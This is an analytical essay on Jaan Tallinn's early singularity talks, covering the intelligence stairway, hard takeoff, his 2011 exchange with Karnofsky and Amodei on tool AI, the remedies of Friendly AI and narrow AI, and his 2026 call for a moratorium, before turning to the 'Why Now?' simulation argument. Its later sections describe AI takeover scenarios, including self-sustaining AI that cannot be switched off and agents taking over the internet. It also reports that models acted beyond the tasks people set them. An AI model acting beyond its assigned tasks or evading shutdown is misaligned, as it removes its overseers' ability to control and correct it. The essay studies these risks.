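# Jaan Tallinn's early talks on the Singularity: the intelligence stairway and "Why now?"

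## The talks and the ideas they assume

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor, and a founding engineer of the internet telephone service Skype. In 2011 and 2012 he gave a series of public talks about the technological singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than humans take over technological progress and change the world in ways we cannot predict. He made two main arguments. One is the "intelligence stairway", a pattern in which optimising processes on Earth keep producing agents more powerful than themselves. The other, "Why Now?", explains the oddity of being alive just before the singularity by supposing that we live in a simulation. Both arguments rely on a few ideas that Tallinn took from other people.

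Jaan Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia and told the online magazine Edge that he spent about ten years writing computer games before turning to internet programming. He worked with the entrepreneurs Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis on Kazaa, a file-sharing network that got them into legal trouble, and then on Skype, which launched in 2003. He sold his shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. He has a degree in theoretical physics from the University of Tartu, where he wrote his thesis on crossing interstellar distances by warping space-time. In December 2012, the organisers of the London event *Singularity Saturday, with Jaan Tallinn and Robin Hanson* printed his description of himself as a "singularitarian/hacker/investor/physicist (in that order)".

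The first word on that list dates from 2009. A lawsuit between Skype's founders and its new owners kept Tallinn away from daily work, and he began to read Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher in California who argued that powerful AI would not turn out well by default. Tallinn met Yudkowsky and started giving money. Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

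### From the last invention to the singularity

Tallinn found the idea of recursive self-improvement most persuasive. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, an onstage conversation with Nathan Labenz, he credited the idea to I. J. Good, a British statistician who wrote about it in 1965, and said he had come across it in Yudkowsky's blog posts. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

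A fictional mathematics professor makes the same argument in *Why Now?*, Tallinn's cartoon lecture (Tallinn, 2012). The professor argues that computers have so far improved only as fast as humans can think and communicate. Once a computer can design other computers, humans are no longer part of the process and that limit disappears. The laws of physics presumably forbid infinitely powerful computers, so the growth does end, but in the professor's account it ends only when the whole universe has become "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

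Good's reasoning does not determine how fast machines would improve. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor, and each successor does the job twice as fast as the one before. The waits are then one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, and the whole series adds up to two years. If each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, every wait is a year, and people have time to watch and intervene. Most of the disagreement about the intelligence explosion, then and since, is over which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

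The machine that starts the process is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do, including designing better machines. By 2011 computers had long since beaten the best humans at chess, and IBM's Watson had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but neither kind of program could write its own successor. An AGI does not have to be conscious, because a program that designs better programs would set off Good's chain whether or not it felt anything. *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012), a report on Tallinn's Cambridge lecture for its organisers, nevertheless explained AGI as machines with self-awareness. The abstract that the organisers, Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, published before the lecture describes the machines only as computers "smarter than their creators" (CSaP, 2012).

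The last step in the chain is superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in practically every field. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined the word in roughly this way in the 1990s, and he was writing a book on the subject while Tallinn was touring.

"Singularity" was a looser word, and in 2007 Yudkowsky sorted its users into three schools. Followers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated exponential curves of technological progress. Followers of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge stressed that we cannot forecast what minds smarter than ours will do, so our picture of the future fails once such minds exist. The third school used the word for Good's intelligence explosion. Tallinn mostly belonged to the third school and relied little on Kurzweil's curves. He also borrowed from the second school, since his London abstract describes a singularity as a situation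 that breaks a given model.

### Hard takeoff

A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion too fast for people to react to or correct. In a soft takeoff, the machines improve slowly enough for humans to stay in charge, or to merge with them, as Kurzweil hoped. Tallinn argued against the merger idea at a Humanity+ UK meeting in 2011, with slides of an intercity train speeding toward someone who hopes to hitch a lift. Wood (2011) recorded Tallinn's three arguments in *Future Technology*.

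Tallinn's first argument was a reply to critics who doubt that exponential growth will last. He said a takeoff requires only that technology at some point produces computers that write software better than humans do, whatever curve the growth follows. His second argument was that the right algorithm can appear without warning, as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did in 1993. His third concerned what he called a hardware overhang. Computers get faster every year that the algorithm for AI stays undiscovered, so the first AI may run on a machine several orders of magnitude more powerful than it needs, with an internet full of other computers to take over.

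These arguments vary in strength. The reply about curves answers an objection but does not show that anything will happen quickly. Wiles surprised the world, but he had worked on his proof for about seven years, so the example is better evidence of secrecy than of speed. The overhang would lead to a hard takeoff, but it exists only if human-level intelligence takes little computing power to run. By 2018 Tallinn was less sure. He told Labenz that deep learning might produce systems at or above human level that could not understand their own workings. In that case there would be no immediate danger of a fast takeoff in a laboratory, though humans would no longer be the best planners on the planet.

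Tallinn's most careful statements from the period come from a telephone call and follow-up emails in May 2011 with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who wanted to know whether the Singularity Institute's work was useful. The two edited the transcript together (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn put the chance of a hard takeoff this century in double digits, and did the same for the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster". He said all hard takeoffs are dangerous because they are one-way transitions that people can neither steer nor reverse. Karnofsky noticed that the edit had dropped an earlier phrase about having no time to react, and Tallinn offered to put it back. But a slow change can also be irreversible, and Tallinn seems to have worried more about irreversibility than speed.

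Karnofsky's main challenge was a machine that only answers questions. Google Maps finds a route and does not drive the car; why should a superhuman predictor be any different? Tallinn divided the possibilities into three:

- The predictor cannot foresee the effects of changes to its own code. It is then not really more powerful than its makers, and there is no takeoff.
- It can foresee them and carries them out, which is the classic runaway.
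- It could improve itself but for some reason does not. Tallinn thought this arrangement unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that keeps asking for the best next step towards some goal and then takes it.

Karnofsky agreed that the third machine would be enormously dangerous, but he worried about a human using it to gain control of the world. He also doubted that self-improvement was the likelier route. He pointed out that superhuman chess programs had come from people writing the right algorithm, and hardly ever from a program teaching itself from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess from the rules alone in 2017, which weakens his example. But humans had designed its learning method, so AlphaZero does not settle the matter in Tallinn's favour.

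Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn had compared safety work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought the comparison assumed too much knowledge, since there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what anyone expected. He also thought that the actions people took to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Tallinn answered that what humans had done to the planet over the last 100,000 years already showed that intelligence was explosive, and that the burden of proof lay with those who thought the work useless. His reply supports the claim that AGI would change a great deal, but it does not address Amodei's point about whether anyone in 2011 knew enough to help.

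On 30 August 2011, Tallinn told a conference of physicists in Copenhagen that AIs superior to humans might wipe us out. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder expressed doubts the next day in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). She expected AI to take much longer than Tallinn did, because a machine would have to run as stably as a human body for long enough to learn how the world works. She also expected a truly intelligent species to see that life is precious. One of her readers replied with the "paperclip maximiser", a factory program that becomes superhumanly capable but still has the sole goal of making paperclips, and so dismantles the Earth for material. Hossenfelder countered that any clever system would discover the value of diversity, since varied ecosystems withstand shocks better than monocultures. That may well be so, but the machine could value some kind of variety without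 obviously having a reason to preserve humans.

In Copenhagen, Tallinn also shared a taxi with the philosopher Huw Price. Price recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Tallinn, Price and the astronomer Martin Rees later founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

### Six talks in fifteen months

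| Date | Place | Title |
|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | Singularity Summit, New York | Balancing the Trichotomy: Individual vs. Society vs. Universe |
| 1 February 2012 | Corpus Christi College, Cambridge | The Intelligence Stairway |
| 16 February 2012 | University of British Columbia, Vancouver | Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences: the "intelligence stairway" |
| 17 July 2012 | University of Sydney | Intelligence Stairway |
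| October 2012 | Singularity Summit, San Francisco | Why Now? A Quest in Metaphysics |
| 15 December 2012 | Birkbeck College, London | The Technological Singularity: Why now? |

The Singularity Summit was the movement's annual conference. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded it in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. About 25 speakers presented over two days, and the audience regularly exceeded 800. Not all of the speakers were believers. The title of the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 2007 talk, "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", summed up the case for a soft takeoff. In 2012 Tallinn spoke after the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the speed of takeoff with Yudkowsky online in 2008 and in person in 2011. Tallinn opened by telling the audience that Hanson's scenarios needed a soft takeoff, while his own would assume a hard one.

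Price announced the Sydney lecture to local philosophers in *Jaan Tallinn (Skype co-founder) on Catastrophic Risk, Sydney Ideas, 17 July* (2012), with an abstract similar to those for the Cambridge and Vancouver lectures. The stairway comes from these three university lectures. In *Official videos from the Singularity Summit*, a thread on Yudkowsky's forum Less Wrong, viewers who discussed the 2011 Summit talk wrote about levels of concern and did not mention a stairway.

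### "Balancing the Trichotomy"

The 2011 talk is about what a person should do, given all this. Labenz remembered Tallinn telling a Summit audience that he had probably just finished the most successful project of his life and now had to work out what to do next. Labenz dated the remark to 2010, but the 2011 talk is Tallinn's first on MIRI's list of Summit speakers.

The "trichotomy" is a conflict between the interests of the individual, of present society and of the future. An engineer who builds a popular but risky technology may do well for himself and please his customers, while the people who would suffer from a disaster decades later have no say in whether he builds it. Tallinn later described the mechanism to Edge, arguing that technology has mostly been good for us because the market rewards products that people want. He said this feedback stops being reliable once a technology is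 powerful enough, or when someone such as the military develops it outside the market.

Tallinn ranked people's concerns in matching levels. Level 3 is concern with existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and he coined the name "CL3 Generation" for people who had taken up this concern. He named Less Wrong as the main influence on his conversion. The forum's members liked the talk but disliked the label. One was reminded of Scientology, and another wondered how "level 2" people would react to the suggestion that they were chasing social status instead of doing what was best for future society. A third thought the three areas of concern made sense but the ranking was poorly motivated, and noted that Tallinn had to keep assuring his listeners that the other levels were fine too.

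The criticism is fair, and Tallinn had a better argument, which he gave to Edge some years later. Inequality and global warming matter a great deal, he said, but he could not make a significant difference to either, whereas hardly anyone was working on existential risk. This argument justifies a choice of cause without ranking the people who choose differently. It assumes that the risk is real and that outsiders can reduce it, which Karnofsky and Amodei had questioned in May.

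Tallinn set three tasks for those who accepted the case: donate, do research and evangelise. He was already donating, although he had conceded to Karnofsky that the Singularity Institute seemed to have enough money for its current work. New donations would help only if it could scale up the search for answers. On research he wanted tools, such as "tripwires" that would escape an AGI's notice and shut it down if it strayed from expected behaviour. Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn replied that he felt like a man with a terminal disease, for whom starting too early is a much smaller mistake than waiting. He rated tools above awareness, but he had the most to offer on awareness. Tallinn said in 2018 that Price had heard the arguments many times but took them seriously only when someone with a practical reputation in software did.

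Tallinn also wanted the people building AI to ask how to make an AGI do what we want. Yudkowsky called this the problem of Friendly AI, and Tallinn thought that pointing it out was by far the Singularity Institute's most important contribution. The developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem. If there is a hard takeoff, developers have to solve it before they switch the machine on.

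## The intelligence stairway and the two ways to stop the climb

In his 2012 lectures, Tallinn offered making AGI friendly as one of two remedies, but by then he preferred the other. He arrived at both through a short history of the planet in which control of the future keeps changing hands.

### From self-replicators to an intelligence explosion

The history begins about 4 billion years ago, when physical systems appeared that could copy themselves. Some copies differed from the originals, and evolution started as the versions that copied themselves best became more common. In *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences*, the abstract for his Vancouver lecture, Tallinn (2012) described evolution as "a set of competing processes, optimising for the fitness of self-replicators". Nobody plans the result, but these processes push the future towards organisms that are good at leaving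 descendants. Tallinn calls the strength of this push optimisation power, the ability of a process or agent to steer the future towards particular outcomes.

Evolution then produced humans, about 100,000 years ago by Tallinn's dating, though the oldest known fossils of our species are roughly three times that age. Humans steer the future far more strongly than evolution does. Evolution improves a design only when a useful mutation occurs by chance and spreads over many generations, whereas a person can think of a better tool, try it and teach others to use it by the next day. Tallinn called this change a phase transition, after which technological progress replaced evolution as the main force shaping the future, though he qualified the claim with "arguably" in the Cambridge abstract that CSaP published. Evolution still outpaces human efforts in some areas, as when bacteria develop resistance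 to new antibiotics, but people now decide what grows on much of the world's land.

Technological progress in turn produces computers. Tallinn asked whether computers smarter than their creators would bring about another such phase transition. If so, AGI would end human-driven technological progress. Machines would take over inventing, including inventing better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Tallinn calls the whole pattern, in which an optimising process produces agents with more optimisation power than itself, the "intelligence stairway".

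Control moves up the stairway without anyone handing it over, because when two forces push the future in different directions, the stronger one has more effect on the outcome. The new agents also need not share the aim of the process that made them. For example, evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, but humans use contraception.

The stairway is weak evidence that a further step is possible, because evolution producing humans is its only example of an optimiser making something stronger than itself. Chemistry produced the first self-replicators, but it was not optimising for anything. The model clearly describes what a further step would mean, but anyone who doubts that the step is possible needs other reasons to believe it is.

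Tallinn gave reasons to think that minds better than ours are possible in emails from June 2011, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). He wrote that human thinking is a recent product of evolution, so it is unlikely to be close to the best possible. Evolution had to build it from unsuitable materials, in a body with many other jobs to do, and selected for the survival of genes rather than for clear thought. A different kind of mind would also have different strengths, such as following extremely long chains of inference. Karnofsky accepted part of this but replied that millions of years of trial and error in the real world shaped the human ability to predict, and that a computer cannot repeat that experiment quickly. He gave substantial probability both to an AGI that could improve its own predictions efficiently and to one that could not. Tallinn's reasons make it likely that better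 minds are possible, but they don't address Karnofsky's doubt, which was about how hard the next improvement is to find.

People who heard the Cambridge lecture counted the steps differently. Loveless put self-replicating genetic material first and humans third, and described the Earth as only now approaching the step where technology replaces evolution. In Tallinn's abstracts, that replacement has already happened. The technology writer John Naughton, who was also there, listed self-replication, evolution, humans, technological progress, AGI, an intelligence explosion and finally Kurzweil's singularity in *Are we really “evolution’s biggest mistake”?* (Naughton, 2012). The counts differ partly because the model mixes processes, such as evolution, with agents, such as humans. The difference matters most in Loveless's version, where humanity still has two transitions ahead of it instead of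 the one in Tallinn's.

### Why the catastrophe would be ecological

In the Sydney abstract that Price circulated, Tallinn warned that an explosion of machine intelligence might take the form of "a sudden global ecological catastrophe". He did not explain "ecological" there. Naughton, who could not follow the reasoning in the lecture, guessed that machines might ignore global warming because they could survive it. Loveless reported that the catastrophe is "almost inevitable" once AGI controls the future, which is a much stronger claim than Tallinn's "might".

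In his exchange with Karnofsky, Tallinn asked him to think of all the species that humans have killed as a side effect of doing other things, without giving them a choice. For example, farmers who drained marshes to make fields killed frogs without intending to. A machine far more capable than we are could treat our surroundings the same way while pursuing a goal unrelated to us. Tallinn imagined one that turns the entire planet into computronium to work out an answer or check it. In another example, a program repeatedly queries a superhuman predictor to find which data to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nobody would want that outcome, but the example shows why he thought of ecology. Humans need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and computers need none of these in the amounts we do.

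He added that the change would be irreversible. Humans have repaired some of the damage they have done to nature because they were still in charge when they noticed it, but they would no longer be in charge to repair damage after an intelligence explosion.

The comparison with other species supports only part of the warning. Human expansion took tens of thousands of years, so the claim that the change would be "sudden" must rest on the assumption of a hard takeoff. Someone who expects a soft takeoff can agree about side effects and still expect time to act. Humans also protect some of the species they care about, so how bad the outcome is depends heavily on what the machine cares about.

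On the May 2011 call, Tallinn had told Karnofsky and Amodei that he put the risk of disaster in the "double digits". In June he added a rough date, giving at least a 10% probability that someone would create AGI within two decades.

### Proving it safe or keeping it narrow

If the danger comes from a machine's goals, one remedy is to settle those goals before anyone switches it on. Tallinn described this as proving that the course of the intelligence explosion will be favourable to humanity, and in Vancouver he called it the "Friendly AI" approach. The other remedy is to confine AIs to narrow domains, so that they cannot replace humans as the drivers of technological progress. For example, a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays may outperform every human at its task without ever designing its successor.

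Tallinn judged the narrow limits "more pragmatic". The abstracts contain no argument for that judgement, but the 2011 emails show that a proof would have to cover even a system that can inspect and rewrite its own code, so the Singularity Institute was looking for a theory of decision-making that a machine would still endorse after changing itself. Tallinn also thought a safe optimiser would have to aim for "enough" of something rather than the maximum. A program instructed to be as certain as possible of an answer can always use one more computer to check it, whereas one instructed to be 99% certain can stop. He noted that the maximising program is easier to write, so developers who do not think about safety will tend to write that one.

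Keeping AI narrow requires no such theory, only that developers recognise when a program is becoming too general and stop. Tallinn therefore called for a coordinated effort to establish and enforce a "practical safety protocol" that would keep AI developers from producing an AGI by accident. According to Loveless, Tallinn thought that a bug in an AI program was the most likely origin of AGI and that an estimated 300 people worldwide might be able to create one, and he hoped for regulation against such accidents. A protocol looks feasible because so few people are involved and most of them, not intending to create an AGI, would have no reason to refuse.

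But Tallinn had already written to Karnofsky that narrow AIs leave their owners open to attack in whatever domains the AIs are bad at, so anyone who drops the limit gains an advantage over those who keep it. He had also predicted that AGI teams would use early versions of their system as extra programmers, much as software engineers use a compiler to compile itself. Teams that improved their system this way, over a long series of repetitions, would know what they were building. When asked, in effect, whether narrow AI in human hands might keep AGI from ever arriving, he put the probability at "significantly below 50%". He was discussing what would happen without a protocol, so the low figure is consistent with his remedy, but it shows how much he was relying on the protocol.

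### The Cambridge objections

Naughton found the lecture entertaining and the audience "intrigued but unconvinced". One listener was sceptical, almost derisive. He did not accept computer chess as a sign of general progress and thought Tallinn had greatly overrated Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as an example of computers understanding people. Another, whom Naughton took for an economist, doubted that computers would ever understand context, and concluded that researchers need only make sure computers never do.

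The complaint about chess was sound in 2012, since a chess program is the kind of narrow system that Tallinn thought safe. The doubt about context no longer holds, because current language models follow long documents and conversations and write working software from loosely worded requests. The economist's conclusion was close to Tallinn's remedy, because a ban on machines that understand context would be a ban on general ones. Naughton himself left with a question that helps Tallinn's case. He wrote that people readily imagine genetically modified organisms or nanotechnology running out of control, and wondered whether they dismiss AGI only because they cannot conceive of a machine smarter than themselves.

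Anil Madhavapeddy, a colleague of Naughton's, made the most specific objections. He thought that any sufficiently advanced AI would maintain itself until it found a more efficient source of resources than the Earth, such as the gas giants, and would have no reason to hurry. But before using Jupiter's resources, an AI would have to build its first rockets and factories somewhere, and the nearest materials are on Earth. It might also not be patient. In a 2026 interview on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast *Manifold*, Tallinn expected AI to run much faster than humans and to prefer small robots because they can move faster. At that speed, a wait that seems short to us would be long for the AI. Madhavapeddy may still be right that some AIs would leave, but they could damage the Earth before they left.

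He also argued that ordinary insecure software was the nearer danger. He pictured a successor to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, accidentally setting off some physical system and wiping out life, and he called general AI an unfortunate distraction from fixing this. He was right about which came first, since insecure computers were already doing harm in 2012. The two problems have since become connected. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that hackers used Anthropic's AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies. An AI trying to spread would use the same weaknesses as those hackers did, so securing software is useful against both dangers.

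### The tool that only reports

Karnofsky's alternative, a system that gives advice the way Google Maps gives directions, would make both of Tallinn's remedies unnecessary if it worked. He wrote it out for Tallinn as a few lines of code. One function works out what the user wants. A loop then goes through the possible actions, a second function predicts the outcome of each, and the program prints the action with the best predicted outcome but does not carry it out. Only the prediction function has to be better than anything humans or computers could manage in 2011.

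Tallinn replied that the prediction function was the part that worried him. Suppose someone asks it a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP, an open problem about which puzzles computers can solve quickly. The system has powerful parts working towards an answer and may know the laws of physics better than we do, so Tallinn asked what guarantees that its search has no harmful side effects. Karnofsky answered that a prediction is a calculation, and that people often consider actions without performing them. Karnofsky's argument was stronger here, because there is no obvious reason why a program that applies a fixed formula to fixed data would seize more computers. Tallinn's worry applies only if the function is itself an agent looking for ways to succeed.

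Tallinn had a stronger argument about what people would do with the tool. Karnofsky agreed that adding the "master" program, which would turn the tool into an agent, was probably easy, but he doubted that developers would do it before they were very confident it was safe. Tallinn expected competition to decide the matter, because groups with rival systems would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to make their predictions stronger and to cut the time a system spends waiting for a human. He argued that Karnofsky's tool would make safety research pointless only if it was the first AGI, had no side effects, and never helped anyone create another kind of AGI. He put the chance of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky thought the disagreement was more about human behavior than computer science.

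Tallinn and Karnofsky each foresaw part of what happened. Modern AI systems begin as predictors. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) explains that developers judge a raw model, before further training, by how well it predicts text. Companies then train it to do tasks such as coding and connect it to programs that let it act, which is the step Tallinn said would be trivial and tempting. They did not wait until they were as confident as Karnofsky expected them to be. Veiga reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July 2026 that some of their models had acted on their own, beyond the tasks people had set them. None of this ended in catastrophe, so it supports Tallinn's view of developers more than his view of the danger.

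### The model in 2026

Companies are building general-purpose AI on purpose and in competition with one another, not by the accident that Tallinn warned of in Cambridge, and they sell it because it is general. Tallinn told Hsu that the world was spending roughly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and very probably less than $1 billion on AI safety, though he admitted that safety spending is hard to count. This most weakens the remedy he thought pragmatic in 2012, because a protocol against accidents has little effect on people who are trying to build such systems. The competition he described to Karnofsky in 2011 turned out to be a better forecast than the accident.

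The upper part of the stairway has held up better. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models", and Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute saw evidence that this speeds up development, but said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go and whether AI could build more capable AI without humans. So machines now share the work of technological progress, while humans still direct it. Tallinn's model has a single transition at this point, but the real one looks more like a gradual change in who does which part of the work.

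Tallinn's account has become more gradual too. The main danger he described to Hsu was self-sustaining AI, which can build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help. He asked listeners to imagine an AI company that automates one job after another, eventually including the chief executive's, and carries on developing AI. The economy shifts towards serving AIs, robots build the data centres, and other machines guard them. By the time people want to stop the process, they may no longer be able to. This can happen without a sudden change in any program, because each replacement makes business sense when the company makes it.

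Tallinn used the same idea to answer people who say we can always pull the plug. He said humans tried to pull the plug on COVID, and it is still going because a virus does not need our help to persist. We can switch AI off today only because it cannot yet maintain its own infrastructure. He thought a capable enough AI might not need the human economy, just as we do not trade with ants or rabbits.

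Tallinn's example of an AI taking over the economy was only an illustration, and he called it "probably not very likely", since every added detail makes a story less probable. He had used the same rule to argue against Karnofsky's tool in 2011. Tallinn also told Hsu that humans mostly keep AI in check by relying on abilities it lacks, and that this cannot last as AI improves. Keeping AIs narrow was a plan to preserve those gaps in ability. It could work only if somebody stopped developers from closing them, and in 2026 economic pressure pushes developers to close them.

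### The call for a moratorium

In December 2026 Tallinn asked governments to resist that pressure. In a BBC interview with Laura Kuenssberg, he predicted "extinction in the next few years" unless people keep control of AI, and said that no government had realised what was about to happen. Dina reported that he said AI capabilities are growing exponentially because AI is helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop". He wanted to pause the training of new models. People could keep using existing ones while governments and researchers developed stronger safeguards, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026). He described the Trump administration's decision to block the release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

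The halt fits neither of his 2012 remedies, though it could buy time for a proof of safety. It also reflects what he learned from an earlier attempt in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, called for a six-month pause in frontier development. No pause followed, and Tallinn told Hsu that the institute had set a deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause is feasible without governments. He considered the US government the most powerful player but deeply conflicted, because so much of the country's economic advantage comes from the AI companies.

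Amodei, who doubted in 2011 that there was a bomb to defuse, now runs Anthropic. In September 2026 he said the industry needed to slow down, and that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He has not called for an outright moratorium, according to International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026).

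Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) noted that some critics suspect large developers ask for rules to protect their lead, and that others regard dire predictions as advertising. The suspicion is reasonable in Tallinn's case, because he led Anthropic's first big funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021, and a halt that leaves current models on sale would favour the companies that already have the best ones. But he gave Karnofsky much the same warning ten years before that investment.

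A halt would also need a workable definition of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected that capping that measure alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches skills, which he thinks may be riskier. Tallinn's halt would avoid that problem if it covered both stages, but inspectors would then have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one.

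## The surprise of living just before the singularity

In his warnings, Tallinn assumes that people alive now can influence how the arrival of machine intelligence goes. In "Why Now?" he asked why anyone should find themselves in that position. He said it had blown his mind that he seemed incredibly lucky to live in an era when the whole universe might be transformed. It had also blown his mind that he might have misunderstood how the universe works, in which case luck had little to do with it. In the summary for the London version, which Hanson quoted in *Em Econ, London Style*, he called it an "incredible coincidence" that we were born just decades before a singularity.

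### The lottery

Tallinn opened with a story from Anna Salamon, who ran the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. She told him that if you win a lottery at odds of about one in ten, you should be glad, but if you win at odds of 10⁻⁶⁰, you should assume you have misunderstood the rules.

The advice follows from ordinary probability. You can compare two explanations of a result by multiplying how likely each one was beforehand by how likely it made the result. Suppose you first put the chance that you had misread the rules, and that every ticket wins, at one in a billion. After a win that had a one in ten chance, luck is still about 100 million times more likely than a misreading, but after a win that had a 10⁻⁶⁰ chance, a misreading is 10⁵¹ times more likely than luck.

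Tallinn never calculated the odds of living when we do. He came closest when he said that the era after the singularity should last at least a trillion trillion times longer than the era before it. A moment picked at random from all of history would then fall before the singularity about once in 10²⁴ tries, which is rare enough for his purpose. But long odds aren't enough for the lottery argument, which also needs another explanation that was reasonably plausible to begin with and would make the experience common.

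Tallinn built his alternative from four premises. His cartoon hero, a programmer named Fred, hears a professor say on television that Fred's work might decide the fate of the universe. Fred hitchhikes to question the professor and learns the premises from strangers along the way.

### Slow lanes and random draws

Fred's first lift gets stuck in traffic, and the driver tells him about an article by Nick Bostrom. Redelmeier and Tibshirani had argued in *Nature* that Canadian drivers only imagine that the next lane is faster, partly because a car that overtakes you stays in view longer than one you overtake. Bostrom (2000) replied in *Cars in the next lane really do go faster* that the drivers are usually right. Cars in a slow lane are closer together, so the lane holds more of them. If 70 cars are in the slow lane and 30 in the fast one, 70% of the drivers have faster traffic in the next lane.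 Slow journeys also take longer, so random snapshots of your driving would mostly show slow lanes.

The example follows a general rule called the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the set of observers among whom you count yourself. Mogensen (2022) formalizes the rule in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. If you learn only that m of the n observers in your class have some property, your probability of having it is m/n. For example, if the guests at a party learn only that the host secretly admires 4 of the 20 of them, each guest should be 20% confident of being one of the 4.

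This premise makes Fred's situation surprising. Most people who follow the rule will be right, which is a practical reason to use it even though nobody drew lots to place Fred in the twenty-first century. If every human who ever lives bets against living just before a singularity, and there are a great many humans, nearly all of them will win the bet.

When Fred asks why he lives now, his odds depend on which class he places himself in, and the choice is hard. On a motorway it is easy, because the question is about drivers. Fred's class could contain all humans, all thinking beings, or only people who expect a singularity soon. Everyone in that last class believes they live just before a singularity, so Fred is ordinary among them.

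Tallinn counted human moments of experience instead of people. He imagined sorting the pictures from the albums of "all the people in the past, present, and future" into lanes on a highway. The rule implies that you should expect to be in a traffic jam, living the most common kind of moment.

### Algorithms, copies and other universes

In a pub, a pool player explains to Fred that atoms behave roughly like billiard balls, so anyone who knows their positions and speeds can calculate where they will go. A brain is made of atoms and turns electrical signals from the senses into signals to the muscles, so it carries out a step-by-step procedure. Tallinn concluded that, for all practical purposes, we are that procedure. Quantum physics adds randomness, but a computer model can include randomness too. He said we have yet to see a physical process that a computer could not in principle model.

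The premise allows experiences on a computer to count as human experiences, so the highway can hold simulated people. It combines the claim that a program could reproduce everything a brain does with the claim that such a program would also produce what the person feels. Tallinn's evidence supports only the first claim, and physics alone does not settle the second. Bostrom (2006) explicitly assumes the second in *Quantity of experience*. Many philosophers accept it, but others, most famously John Searle, do not.

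The pool player works at a sleep institute, where Fred accepts a free bed for two nights. On the second morning a scientist tells him that a machine copied him and his room on the first night and merged the two rooms on the second. Fred spent the day in between as two identical people and noticed nothing. Tallinn said it is absurd for Fred to ask that day whether he is in the left room or the right one, because he is in both. If identical copies of the Earth existed across the universe, it would be equally absurd to ask which one we are seeing.

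The story is meant to make it easier to accept that one person's life could happen in many places at once, but it is less convincing about Fred's question. Suppose the scientist has painted the corridor red outside the left room and blue outside the right one, and asks Fred through the door what colour he expects to see. Both Freds can understand the question, and both should answer that red and blue are equally likely. Fred's question about which room he is in can still have an answer even if he doesn't know it.

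The last premise comes from a cosmologist who is also hitchhiking. He tells Fred that patterns in the background radiation left over from the early universe point to a very large, perhaps infinite, universe, and that we can see only a small part of it. The physical constants in our part also look finely tuned for stars and life. Either some process set them, or the universe as a whole is so varied that every combination of values occurs somewhere. Tallinn took the second option, a multiverse. If it is big enough, our experiences repeat in it, some far more often than others.

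A very large universe would not be enough to guarantee a second Fred. Even one a thousand times the size of the part we can see would almost certainly not contain him. In an infinite universe, as Bostrom explains, random processes have some chance of producing a brain in any possible state, so every such state occurs somewhere with probability one. The radiation is consistent with an infinite universe but does not prove that ours is infinite.

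A single civilisation that ran many simulations of its past would be enough to make simulated people outnumber the originals, so Tallinn's argument does not need the multiverse. The multiverse adds more places where such a civilisation could exist, but it also causes the problem of infinity.

### Who is on the highway

Tallinn expected the era of superintelligences to be by far the longest in history, but he put only human pictures on the highway. He didn't explain why he left out the rest, and the choice makes a large difference to Fred.

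If humans died out at the singularity, roughly one in thirteen of all humans would be alive just before it, since at least 100 billion people have lived so far and about 8 billion are alive today. More people would have lived in the last century of human history than in any earlier one, so Fred would already be in a traffic jam, even without simulations.

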